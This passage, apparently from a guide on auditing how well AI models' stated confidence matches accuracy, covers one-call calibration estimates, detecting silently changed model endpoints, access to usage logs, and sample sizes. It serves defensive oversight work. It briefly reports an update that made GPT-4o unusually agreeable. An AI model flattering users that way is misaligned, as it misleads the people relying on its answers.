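- If the statement is false and p is at least t, the loss is t.
- Otherwise the loss is 0.

Each loss depends only on which side of t the hidden probability lies, and a single call reveals that. Twice the average loss over all thresholds between 0 and 1 is the Brier score for the statement:

(p − y)² = 2 ∫₀¹ L_t dt

where y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The auditor therefore draws t at random between 0 and 1, makes one call, and records 2L_t.

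If the earlier statement with p = 0.8 is true, a draw of t = 0.3 gives a loss of 0, and a draw of t = 0.9 gives a loss of 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2. 80% of draws fall below 0.8 and give a loss of 0, while the other 20% give an average loss of 0.2. The expected loss is therefore 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which equals (0.8 − 1)². If the statement is false, every draw up to 0.8 gives a loss of 2t, and the expected loss is 0.64, or 0.8².

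One such number is a very noisy measure of one statement, but the average over many statements is an unbiased estimate of the Brier score. For N statements, the random thresholds add at most 1/(3N) to the variance of this average. With 1,000 statements, that is a standard deviation of 0.018 or less, on top of the usual sampling error.

Calibration error takes more statements to estimate. The auditor divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal bands, splits the statements at random into as many groups, and gives each group the lower edge of one band as its threshold. To measure the band from 0.8 to 0.9, the auditor gives each statement at or above its group's threshold the value y − 0.85, where y is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and gives every other statement 0. The auditor then subtracts the average for the group with threshold 0.9 from the average for the group with threshold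 0.8. Statements above 0.9 count in both averages and cancel out, apart from random differences between the groups. The result is roughly the band's share of statements multiplied by the gap between the observed frequency in the band and 0.85. The estimated calibration error is the sum of the absolute values of these results over all bands.

Since each band relies on only two of the groups, the estimate improves slowly as the number of statements, N, grows. Its expected squared error has an upper bound of order N^(−2/5), compared with N^(−2/3) for an auditor who can see the probabilities. Cutting the bound to a tenth takes about 316 times as many statements, instead of 32. The bound assumes that the observed frequency changes smoothly with p. Plaud and colleagues do not rule out a faster one-call method.

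They tested the method on four open models whose hidden probabilities they could read. The test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions from BoolQ and 56,168 true-or-false statements made from the multiple-choice test MMLU. The last two columns below give the typical error in estimating the ECE of the hidden probabilities, either by the one-bit method or by asking the model to state its confidence.

| Model and dataset | ECE of hidden probabilities | Error of one-bit method | Error using stated confidence |
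|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, BoolQ | 0.218 | 0.025 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BoolQ | 0.114 | 0.018 | 0.208 |
| Mistral 7B, BoolQ | 0.265 | 0.011 | 0.089 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, BoolQ | 0.346 | 0.057 | 0.143 |
| Gemma 2 9B, MMLU | 0.131 | 0.001 | 0.110 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 0.060 | 0.012 | 0.404 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 0.145 | 0.001 | 0.298 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 0.194 | 0.021 | 0.018 |

The one-bit method was the most accurate of the one-call methods in six of the eight cases. Both exceptions involved Qwen, whose probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1. The one-bit method's error in estimating the Brier score was below 0.007 in every case. The table also shows that stated confidence can be a poor substitute for a hidden probability. For Llama on MMLU, using it produced an error more than six times the quantity being estimated.

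Most of these results come from simulated replies. Plaud and colleagues made 4,000 real calls with the bias setting, found that every reply matched the hidden probability, and calculated the rest. They did not test a commercial interface. They found that swapping the labels A and B changed the probability of the same judgment by 4 points on average for Gemma and 23 for Mistral. They therefore randomly chose which label meant "true" for each question, and an auditor should do the same.

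The method needs two possible answers, each a single token, greedy decoding, and a provider that still offers the bias setting. OpenAI offers it on "supported Chat Completions models", with values from −100 to 100. It advises checking how each model splits text into tokens, since a leading space or a capital letter can change the tokens. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, support for settings varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. In August 2025, Microsoft listed the bias setting, token probabilities and temperature (which controls randomness) as unsupported for reasoning models. Before relying on the method, an auditor can check that the setting works by asking easy questions with a large bias towards the wrong answer. If the model still answers correctly, the setting has no effect.

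Even where it works, the method tests the model's internal probabilities, so it cannot confirm or refute a claim about the percentages that a product displays. It also makes the model answer immediately in a single token, and the probabilities may be quite different when the model first reasons in writing.

### What to record

Another auditor should be able to repeat the procedure from the written record. The rules below would suit the medicines assistant, and the auditor should settle on them before the first call.

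| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Keep the full text, including any added system instructions, the scale for the number, and whether the answer or the number comes first. |
| Settings | Record search, reasoning effort, temperature and the limit on output length. Use the product's defaults if the claim is about the product. |
| Date and version | Store the time of every call and all version information that comes back with the reply. |
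| Repeats | Score the first reply to each question. Ask a random 200 questions five times each to measure variation, and report that separately. |
| Refusals | Count them by domain and publish the count next to the score. |
| Unreadable numbers | Keep the raw reply, apply one written rule for reading numbers, and count the failures by domain. |

The record should include reasoning effort because callers choose it, from "none" upwards in the interface that OpenAI documents. Even identical settings do not guarantee identical replies. According to OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, the company sometimes changes a model's configuration, and callers can notice this from a code called the system fingerprint. The code helps to establish which version answered, but it may not be conclusive.

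Scoring one reply per question matches what a user sees. Averaging the probabilities from several replies before scoring would make the system look better. Suppose it states a 0.9 chance that a false statement is true, and 0.5 when asked again. The two Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.25, which average 0.53, but the averaged probability of 0.7 gets a better score of 0.49.

The rule for extracting the number from a model's reply also affects the result. Plaud and colleagues took the first number of two or three digits and raised anything below 50 to 50. This is reasonable when a model chooses between true and false, because a confidence below 50% would mean the other answer was more likely. For an open question, the same rule would change a stated 30% to 50% and miss 5% because it has only one digit. The rule found no number in about 5% to 7% of replies from Llama and Mistral.

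Like refusals, missing numbers are seldom random. In one of Kim and Kang's combinations, 10% of replies lacked a usable answer and number, often because a long answer reached the length limit before the model stated its probability. Dropping those replies removes the questions that produce long answers. Raising the length limit solves that particular problem.

For replies that are still missing, the auditor can calculate how much they could change the score. Each one would have added between 0 and 1 to the sum of squared errors. If 6% of replies are missing and the others have a Brier score of 0.17, the score for all questions lies between 0.16 and 0.22. The auditor should do the same calculation for refusals, especially because a provider could use them to improve its result. If the system would pass at one end of the range and fail at the other, the auditor should report the result as inconclusive.

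## Access to versions, products and usage records

An outside auditor often has only a paid account. Through the provider's programming interface (API), the auditor can send any question, choose some of the settings and store the replies. Each reply includes a model name, but the provider decides which model and configuration that name refers to. The auditor also sees only its own questions and has to guess what the public asks.

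A consumer chat app is harder to test than the API because it adds hidden instructions to every conversation and may also add web search, notes about the user and a choice between models. When OpenAI brought GPT-5 to ChatGPT in August 2025, for example, a router sent each message either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons first. Auditing one of those models through the API would not have shown how well calibrated ChatGPT's answers were.

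### What a model name fixes

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) argue in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that a finding about an AI system loses its value if nobody can tell later which system it was about. A provider can change the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the built-in instructions, the search tools, the filters or the hardware without changing the system's name. In April 2025, a training update made GPT-4o in ChatGPT unusually agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew it within four days. Users could not tell which version they had because the name stayed the same throughout.

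The best-known study of changes in ChatGPT's behaviour, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), tested whether the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 could identify which of 1,000 numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June GPT-4 had largely stopped writing out its reasoning and called almost every number composite. Half the numbers were prime, so its 51.1% mostly reflects the mix of questions. Chen and colleagues did not collect stated probabilities, but a model that stated 84% confidence in March and still did so in June would have become overconfident by 33 percentage points. The two versions were separately labelled snapshots, so the study is evidence that an update can make a model much worse at a task, but not that OpenAI secretly changed a pinned version.

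Providers now make more definite promises, but the form of a model's name doesn't show which promise applies. Anthropic says that it does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID. Since the 4.6 generation, its undated names have been pinned versions, so "claude-sonnet-4-6" always refers to the same snapshot. But "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias, a name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot. OpenAI documents its dated names as pinned, but a user's list in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on its developer forum, gives no dated names for the GPT-5.6 models. In *Same-Number Citation Swaps* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026), Jev's replies came with a dated version, while those from GPT-4.1-mini came with only an alias.

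A promise about weights and configuration does not rule out accidents. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. If accuracy on those requests had dropped by 20 points while stated confidence stayed the same, the overall gap between confidence and accuracy would have grown by only 3.2 points, so a previously calibrated system could still have passed an audit with a five-point tolerance.

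OpenAI's system fingerprint is a code meant to alert callers to a changed configuration, but it changes too often for auditors to use it to tell when the model has changed. Ristea and Mavroudis sent one fixed request 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026. The four dated names each returned between 37 and 163 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's replies. OpenAI has also deprecated the field and leaves it out of its newer interface.

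Companies eventually retire pinned versions. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but previews may get only two weeks. It plans to shut down the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after the date in its name. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got three months' notice. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the loss of access for comparative studies among the downsides of retiring models. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights, but outsiders cannot query a stored model unless the company makes it available again.

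### Testing whether the model has changed

Since names and codes are unreliable, researchers compare the replies themselves. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect two batches of replies to the same prompts, one from a trusted copy of the model and one from the *endpoint*, the address at which a provider serves it. They then test whether replies differ more between the batches than within them. With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against watermarks and less precise copies of the weights, meaning that it caught the typical alteration about three times in four. In summer 2024 they applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, at less than $1 per audit, and found that 11 differed from the published weights. Auditors have no trusted copy of a closed model, but they can compare against replies stored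 at the start of the audit.

Chauvin and colleagues made such checks cheap enough to run every hour. Their method relies on prompts for which two possible first words are almost tied. At temperature 0, where a model should always output its top-scoring token, tiny variations in computation decide such ties, so the reply varies from call to call. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie. The test has five steps:

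1. Send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0, and keep five that produce more than one first word. At most endpoints, finding a suitable prompt took fewer than 1,500 requests.
2. Send each of the five prompts 50 times and store the share of each first word. This takes 250 requests.
3. At every later check, send each prompt three times, which takes 15 requests.
4. For each prompt, add up the absolute differences between the old and new shares, halve the sum, and average the results over the five prompts.
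5. Report a change if the average stays below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four.

Suppose a prompt originally gave "red" and "blue" 25 times each. If the model is unchanged, three new replies have a 75% chance of splitting two to one, for a distance of 1/6, and a 25% chance of all agreeing, for a distance of 1/2. The expected distance is 0.25. If the model now always returns "red", the distance is 0.5, and if it returns only new answers, the distance is 1. With five such prompts, an unchanged model reaches an average of 0.5 only when each prompt gives three identical replies, which happens about once in 1,000 checks.

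Hourly checks need about 131,000 requests a year. Chauvin and colleagues put the cost at $0.52 per endpoint for the inexpensive models they monitored and $2.20 at GPT-4.1's prices. In daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days, they found lasting changes at eight. A public changelog confirmed that at one of the eight, Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model with twice as many parameters.

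The method has limits. In a wider survey of 131 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues found suitable prompts for no more than 78% of them, and they left out expensive models. A test of the first word would also miss changes the provider makes after the model replies, such as rescaling the percentages a product displays. To catch those changes, the auditor can have the system give probabilities for the same list of statements at every check and compare the results.

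An even cheaper test works where a provider returns token probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints for more than four months and compared the probabilities of the first token. At GPT-4.1's prices, this costs $0.14 a year. They found 37 suspected changes, none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. That result and the rotating fingerprint codes come from different periods, but together they suggest that a new code does not always mean the model behaves differently. The researchers also asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the data this test needs.

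An auditor who reaches a model through a reseller also risks being given a cheaper one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that replies sold as GPT-5 by one unofficial reseller differed statistically from the official ones. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a test for such substitutions in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*. The test asks the reseller's model to make five trivial choices, such as picking a number from a list, 50 times each, and compares the answers with 1,000 stored replies per question from a trusted endpoint. For the four models whose costs they calculated, the 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and the verdict was right more than 99.5% of the time. But that average includes 15 substitutions for every genuine endpoint, so a false-alarm rate of 5% would lower it by only 0.3 points. An auditor who runs the test frequently needs a stricter threshold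 to limit false alarms.

An alarm does not show what changed. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) monitor endpoints with 800 short requests every few hours. After one alarm, the provider Parasail confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. Such a move may well leave calibration unchanged. When an alarm occurs, the auditor should repeat some of the checked questions and ask the provider for an explanation.

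A test that raises no alarm does not prove that the model is the same either, especially if the provider recognises the test prompts (a later section covers special treatment of audit traffic). Stronger proof needs the provider's help. Ristea and Mavroudis describe *attestation*, in which secure hardware signs each reply with a key tied to the exact weights and configuration, so that any change to them would produce a different attestation report. They consider this the right tool for high-stakes regulation, but say that the key management it needs does not yet exist for commercial AI. Attestation also fails if the provider controls the whole attestation system.

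### Why usage records matter, and what blocks them

Even when auditors test a pinned version, their questions need to match real use. The four-domain plan for a general assistant gave medicine doses a weight of 30%, and the overall gap was 1.1 points. If medicines made up 60% of real use, with 15% each for tax and documents and 10% for events, the same domain results would give a gap of 4.0 points. Correcting the weights requires only a count of questions by subject, which is the least sensitive information an auditor can request from a provider. An auditor who could read the questions themselves would also learn how often users write vaguely, paste in long documents or ask follow-up questions.

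Privacy is the most obvious obstacle to sharing usage records. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and families, and deleting names doesn't always hide who is writing. The records also contain trade secrets, both the provider's and those of business customers whose contracts may forbid sharing.

The third obstacle would remain even if the provider handed over everything, because usage logs contain questions and answers but seldom record whether the answers were right. A thumbs-up shows that a user was pleased, but a user who doesn't know the right dose of a drug can be pleased with a wrong one. The log also has no stated probability unless the product gave one at the time, and an auditor who asks the question again to get one may receive a different answer.

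Experts can grade a random sample instead. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* tested this by dividing GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 benchmark questions into groups by stated confidence and sampling from each group. With 200 graded answers, the typical error in estimated overall accuracy was 2.5 points when groups were sampled in proportion to their size, and 4.6 points when all groups got equal numbers. Simple random sampling would give about 2.8 points, so the gain from grouping is small. Having another model do most of the grading saved human work for only 6 of 56 pairs of models on that benchmark, even under favourable assumptions. Measuring calibration is harder than estimating overall accuracy, because it requires enough answers at each level of confidence.

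### Four ways to get at real use

| Remedy | What the auditor gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Donated conversations | The full text, from users who agree to share it | Donors may differ from other users and hold back sensitive conversations |
| Computation on the provider's premises | Totals from a program that the auditor writes and the provider runs | The auditor cannot see whether the records are complete or the program ran unaltered |
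| Secure environment | Supervised access to records, with only approved results allowed out | Access is slow and costly, and the provider may control who enters and what leaves |
| Timestamped commitment | Proof that answers and probabilities existed before the outcomes | It does not prove that the file is complete |

Having users donate their chats requires the least cooperation from the provider. People can demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about them under Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and pass it on. That copy should include most of their own chats. Large public collections also exist already. Chauvin and colleagues used one of them, LMSYS-Chat-1M, to imitate ordinary traffic in their experiments. It contains real conversations with many models, collected from websites where people tried out and compared chatbots. Those people may ask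 different things from someone checking a prescription.

Computation on the provider's premises protects users better if the provider adds random noise to each total. Under *differential privacy*, the noise is large enough that nobody can tell with confidence whether any one person's record was included. If each person contributes at most one answer, a common method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε to a count, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 1, the standard deviation is 1.4 answers, or 0.35 percentage points in a band of 400 answers. With ε = 0.1, it is 14 answers, or 3.5 points, which would use up most of a five-point tolerance.

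Adding noise or releasing only totals does not solve the problem of missing outcomes, because someone still has to read and grade the answers. This is the main argument for a secure environment, where pharmacists, for example, could grade the real text and take away only the counts.

A timestamped commitment uses a *hash*, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. The provider publishes the hash of its forecasts before the events and the file afterwards, and anyone can check that the two match. Each record needs a long random string, since otherwise an outsider could try all 101 whole percentages and see which one fits. The provider must also be limited to one commitment per period, or it could commit to ten sets of forecasts and reveal only the best.

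These methods work better in combination. A provider could publish a hash of a month's complete log. The auditor would then pick records at random for experts to grade in a secure environment. To test whether the log is complete, the auditor could ask 100 questions from ordinary accounts during the month and later look for them in the log. If the provider had dropped 5% of records at random, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one of the 100 was missing. This check would not catch a provider that dropped only embarrassing answers, unless some of the auditor's questions had produced such answers.

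### Permission to test

An audit can also break the provider's terms of service. In 2025, OpenAI's consumer terms prohibited using a program to extract output, and Anthropic's prohibited automated access without an API key or explicit permission. An auditor of a chat app may therefore have to employ people to type the questions. At two minutes each, 3,000 questions take 100 hours, which costs little compared with paying experts to write and grade them.

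A provider's terms on benchmarking can conflict with good audit design. The general terms of Amazon Web Services, which sells access to other companies' models, have allowed customers to publish benchmarks only if they disclose everything needed to replicate the results. An auditor could hardly meet that condition while keeping its anchor questions secret. The auditor should save a copy of the terms before first querying a model and settle such conflicts with the provider in writing.

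In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and not to suspend their accounts. The promise about accounts matters more to a continuing audit, because losing access ends the audit at once. Legislation may not help prevent suspensions. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against a copyright exemption for this kind of research, partly because the obstacle was the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. A company can, however, withdraw a voluntary promise.

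### Does any right of access reach calibration data?

The European Commission has the strongest public power. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts and demand access to a model through an API or other technical means, including source code. But it can use this power only to check compliance with the Act when documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. Overconfidence about medicine doses might not be grounds for using it. An outside auditor cannot start such an evaluation and has no right to see the results.

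Other laws partly address the problem. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to document their evaluation results, and the Commission can request those documents, but the Act does not specifically require providers to measure calibration. Its rules for high-risk systems, which do not apply yet, will require providers to declare accuracy figures. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data for studying systemic risks, but only from platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large. In California, according to Ristea and Mavroudis, developers must disclose any "substantial modification" of a frontier model. A small update that changes the stated probabilities may not count as substantial.

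None of these laws gives an independent auditor the right to obtain stated probabilities matched with outcomes. An auditor who needs more access than a paid account provides has to negotiate for it, as the outside assessors now working inside some AI companies have done. A later section covers their contracts.

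## How many checked answers are needed, and when a change is real

Even an auditor with full access to a system has to pay people to check its answers. The number of checked answers largely determines what an audit costs and the smallest fault it can detect.

### One group of answers

Suppose a system states 0.90 for a group of answers, and the auditor suspects that only 85% of them are right. The test may raise a false alarm about a calibrated system, and auditors usually accept a 5% chance of that. It may also miss a real fault. The chance of catching the fault is the test's *power*, and 80% is a common target. For a stated probability p₀ and a true rate p₁, the number of checked answers is about

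n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit, split between overconfidence and underconfidence, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power.

| Stated probability | True rate | Checked answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 780 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 315 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 85 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 980 |

An audit with ten groups in each of eight domains has 80 groups. At 315 checked answers per group, each version requires about 25,000 checked answers, or $126,000 if each check costs $5. The real figure would be higher, because groups near 0.50 need more than twice as many answers and some groups fill slowly. If only 2% of answers fall into a group, the auditor has to ask nearly 16,000 questions to get 315 answers in that group.

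Showing that a system is calibrated can take more answers than catching a fault. Under the medicines specification, a provider passes only if the whole 95% interval lies within five points of zero. With 400 checked answers, the interval extends 2.9 points either way at a stated probability of 0.9, but 4.8 points at 0.6. At 0.6, even a perfectly calibrated system would therefore pass less than one time in ten and would otherwise get an inconclusive result. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would need about 380 checked answers at 0.9 and about 1,000 at 0.6. The specification's minimum of 400 per band is therefore too low for the middle of the scale.

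Free software can calculate such intervals. In May 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published Calzone, a package for medical devices that use AI. It computes ECE, the calibration slope and other measures with confidence intervals. The agency warns that the results may mislead if the data contain wrong labels or do not represent the intended users.

### Why small samples distort ECE

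ECE averages absolute gaps, so chance errors in opposite directions do not cancel. In a calibrated group with nₖ answers and a true rate of q, the absolute gap averages about 0.8 × √(q(1 − q)/nₖ). If n answers are spread evenly over ten groups from 0.05 to 0.95, a perfectly calibrated system will have an average ECE of about 1/√n, which is 0.10 for 100 answers, 0.03 for 1,000 and 0.01 for 10,000. On the 200 questions of ConfidenceBench it would be 0.07, about what the benchmark reported for Claude Opus 4.6, although a perfectly calibrated model that states only a few high confidence values would average less. An auditor can estimate the average ECE that any system would have if it were perfectly calibrated by simulating random outcomes at exactly the stated rates, calculating ECE and repeating this a few thousand times.

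Wide groups cause an error in the other direction. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved that grouping can hide some of the true calibration error but never add to it, because overconfidence in one part of a group offsets underconfidence in another. When they tested a recalibrated image classifier on 25,000 images, its calibration error seemed to be about 0.02 with 15 groups, but finer groups showed that it was at least twice that. Their measure is the square root of the reliability term, and they found the same pattern for ECE. They also showed that no finite number of groups is sure to reveal the full error of a system that can state any value.

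Using narrower groups requires more checked answers. With the usual estimate, the number required grows in proportion to the number of groups. Kumar and colleagues proved that with a small-sample correction from meteorology, it grows only with the square root of the number of groups, so going from 10 groups to 100 takes about three times as many answers instead of ten times.

### The "verification tax"

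Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, asks how accurately any method could estimate ECE. The answer depends on three quantities:

- m is the number of checked answers.
- ε is the share of the system's answers that are wrong.
- L limits how fast the gap between stated probability and observed frequency can change along the scale. If L is 1, the gaps at 0.90 and 0.95 can differ by at most 0.05.

In the worst case that these limits allow, the error of the best method shrinks in proportion to

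(Lε/m)^(1/3)

The cube root comes from a trade-off between wide and narrow groups. With B groups of equal width, cancellation within groups can hide an error of up to L/B. Each group has about m/B answers, so chance adds an error of about √(εB/m). The two errors are equal when B = (L²m/ε)^(1/3), and each is then (Lε/m)^(1/3).

For L = 1, an error rate of 10% and 1,000 checked answers, the formula gives 0.046. Lowering this to 0.01 would take 100,000 answers. Halving this figure takes eight times as many answers, whereas halving the error in an estimate of accuracy takes four times as many.

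Wang concludes that better models are harder to audit, which is true if the tolerance shrinks with the error rate. An auditor who wants the error in ECE to be at most half the error rate ε needs 8L/ε² answers. For L = 1, that is 800 answers at an error rate of 10% and 80,000 at 1%. If the tolerance is fixed at five percentage points, a more accurate system takes fewer answers to audit. Distinguishing a stated confidence of 0.95 from a true accuracy of 0.90 takes about 185 answers, compared with 315 for a stated 0.90 and a true 0.85.

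Wang calls the formula's value a "verification floor" and treats smaller differences as noise. But the formula leaves out an unknown constant, and the proof of the lower bound loses a factor that depends on the logarithm of m, so a floor of 0.046 might really be 0.01 or 0.1. L is also uncertain. Wang estimated it at 1.41 for one Llama model on the MMLU benchmark, with a 95% interval from 1.13 to 3.02. The proof also assumes that stated probabilities vary continuously within some range, but many language models state only a few rounded numbers. An auditor who gives each of those numbers its own group avoids any loss from cancellation, so the cube root does not apply.

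With 14,042 questions, an error rate of 0.16 and L = 1.4, the calibration floor for MMLU is 0.025, not the 0.028 given in Wang's main text. That is about four times the floor for accuracy, which is 0.006. Wang also compares differences in accuracy with the floor for calibration when arguing that the data cannot rank three models at all on 65% of MMLU's subjects. In professional law, with 1,534 questions, Wang dismisses a lead of four points on this basis, although Wang's own formula for accuracy gives a floor of about 2.3 points.

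### Why some answers must be checked

Checking answers is expensive, but an auditor cannot in general avoid it by judging calibration from the system's outputs alone. Wang shows this with two imaginary worlds in which a system gives the same answers to the same questions and states 0.9 every time. In the first world, 90% of the answers are right, so ECE is 0. In the second, the facts are different and every answer is wrong, so ECE is 0.9. A method that never consults the facts receives identical data in both worlds and has to return the same estimate, which will be wrong by at least 0.45 in one of them. (Wang puts the minimum at 0.5, but an answer stated at 0.9 cannot be overconfident by more than 0.9.) More questions, more computing power or access to the model's weights would not change this.

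The argument covers a second model that acts as judge and sees only the questions and answers. It is a worst-case result, and a judge that knows a lot about medicines will usually give different verdicts in the two worlds. But nobody can tell how good those verdicts are without checking some of them against an outside source of truth.

Wang's experiments add little to the proof. In them, models' confidence usually rose with accuracy but mostly had no significant correlation with the size of the calibration gap. Some of those correlations appear to have been calculated from only three groups of answers, too few to detect even a strong relationship.

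### Choosing which answers to check

Since queries take little effort, an auditor can ask the system many questions and read the stated probabilities before deciding which answers to send to the experts. Wang proves that choosing the confidence levels this way improves the rate to √(ε/m), which no longer depends on L. The auditor spends half the budget learning at which levels the system is overconfident or underconfident, and the other half checking answers at the levels where the direction is clear. Once the direction is known, the auditor can average signed gaps, so chance errors cancel again.

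For L = 2.5, ε = 0.16 and 10,000 checked answers, the formulas give 0.034 for random checking and 0.004 for chosen levels. This is a gain of about 8.6-fold, not the fivefold gain Wang states, but both formulas omit constants. In a test on MMLU results with 2,000 checked answers, the typical error for three models was between 0.008 and 0.009.

The number of answers the auditor checks at each confidence level must not affect that level's weight in the expected calibration error (ECE), which is its share of all answers. If 60% of all answers have a stated probability of 0.95, the gap between 0.95 and the fraction of those answers that are correct counts for 60% of ECE, even if the auditor checks equal numbers at every level. Within each level, the auditor must pick answers at random.

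### Sharing the work with a model

A model can grade every answer while experts check a random sample of its verdicts. The estimated share of right answers in a group is then

(share the model accepts) + (average of expert's label minus model's verdict in the sample)

The second term removes the model's bias. The method reduces the number of expert checks needed only if the model and the experts seldom disagree. In a group where 90% of answers are right, the experts' labels have a variance of 0.09. If the model disagrees with the experts on 5% of answers, equally often in each direction, the differences between their labels and the model's have a variance of only 0.05. About 175 expert checks then give the same precision as 315 without the model, provided the model has graded many more answers. If the model disagrees on 16%, the variance is 0.16, and this simple correction gives a less precise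 estimate than the expert labels alone.

Good judges of strong systems are hard to find. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* found that using a judge saved human labels for six pairs of models on its text benchmark and for none on its image benchmark. The study used a related method, which corrects for the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. The best pair, GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, cut human labels by about 31%. On the image benchmark, GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of right answers but also 40% of wrong ones. With the cost of running the judge included, the best pair saved money once a human label cost more than $0.09, and the worst of the six once it cost more than $21.55.

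These results are about accuracy. For calibration, the correction has to work separately at each confidence level, because a judge may miss confident mistakes far more often than hesitant ones.

### Testing while answers come in

An ordinary test keeps false alarms at 5% only if the auditor fixes the number of answers in advance and tests once. If the auditor runs a separate test on a calibrated system every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Testing a growing set of answers up to ten times, and stopping at the first significant result, raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 19%. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) warns that daily checks at the 5% level will almost certainly raise false alarms within a year.

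Waiting until the end of a test can also hide a bias that appeared partway through. In *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) describe a forecaster who plans to test a year of daily forecasts and notices a strong bias after six months. An ordinary test is not valid if she stops there, but if she continues, the bias may reverse and disappear from the annual figures.

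An auditor can use *e-values* to test whether forecasts are calibrated. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the forecasts are calibrated. The auditor multiplies the e-values together as outcomes arrive. By Ville's inequality, if the forecasts are calibrated, the chance that the product ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often the auditor looks.

Suppose a system states 0.9 and the auditor suspects that the true rate is 0.8. The auditor starts with an evidence score of 1 and declares the system overconfident if the score reaches 20. Each right answer multiplies the score by 0.8/0.9, or 0.889, and each wrong one by 0.2/0.1, or 2. If the system is calibrated, the expected multiplier is 0.9 × 0.889 + 0.1 × 2 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. With 7 wrong answers in the first 20, the score is 0.889¹³ × 2⁷, or about 28, and the auditor can stop.

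If the true rate is 0.8, the logarithm of the product grows on average by

0.8 × ln 0.889 + 0.2 × ln 2 = 0.044

per answer. It has to reach ln 20, or 3.0, which takes about 68 answers on average. The true average is slightly higher, perhaps 73, because the last wrong answer usually carries the product past 20. Individual audits vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 60 answers. For comparison, a one-sided test of fixed size needs 69 answers for 80% power, and it has to stop there even if the result is unclear.

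The test works poorly if the auditor guesses the wrong rate. At a true rate of 0.85 it takes nearly 780 answers on average, and above about 0.855 the product tends to shrink, so the test may never detect the fault. A test designed for 0.85, with multipliers of 0.944 and 1.5, would detect that fault after about 245 answers. The auditor can run several tests at once and average their products, because an average of e-values is an e-value. If the true rate is 0.8 and one of three tests was designed for it, averaging the three delays a result by at most about 25 answers. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) outlines the same kind of monitoring for a deployed yes-or-no classifier.

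Arnold and colleagues designed their tests for forecasts of quantities such as temperature. *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (2022) provides a version for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an answer is right. This test uses isotonic regression, the merging procedure in CORP, so the auditor does not have to guess a single alternative rate.

If a system makes a 30-day forecast every day, it makes each new forecast before the outcomes of the previous 29 are known, so the simple product is no longer valid. Arnold and colleagues split the forecasts into 30 separate sequences, average the highest product that each has reached, and raise the threshold by a factor of 2.718 × ln 30, from 20 to about 185. Another correction scales the product down to allow for the worst outcomes still to come, but *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) notes that this greatly reduces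 the test's power.

### Comparing two versions

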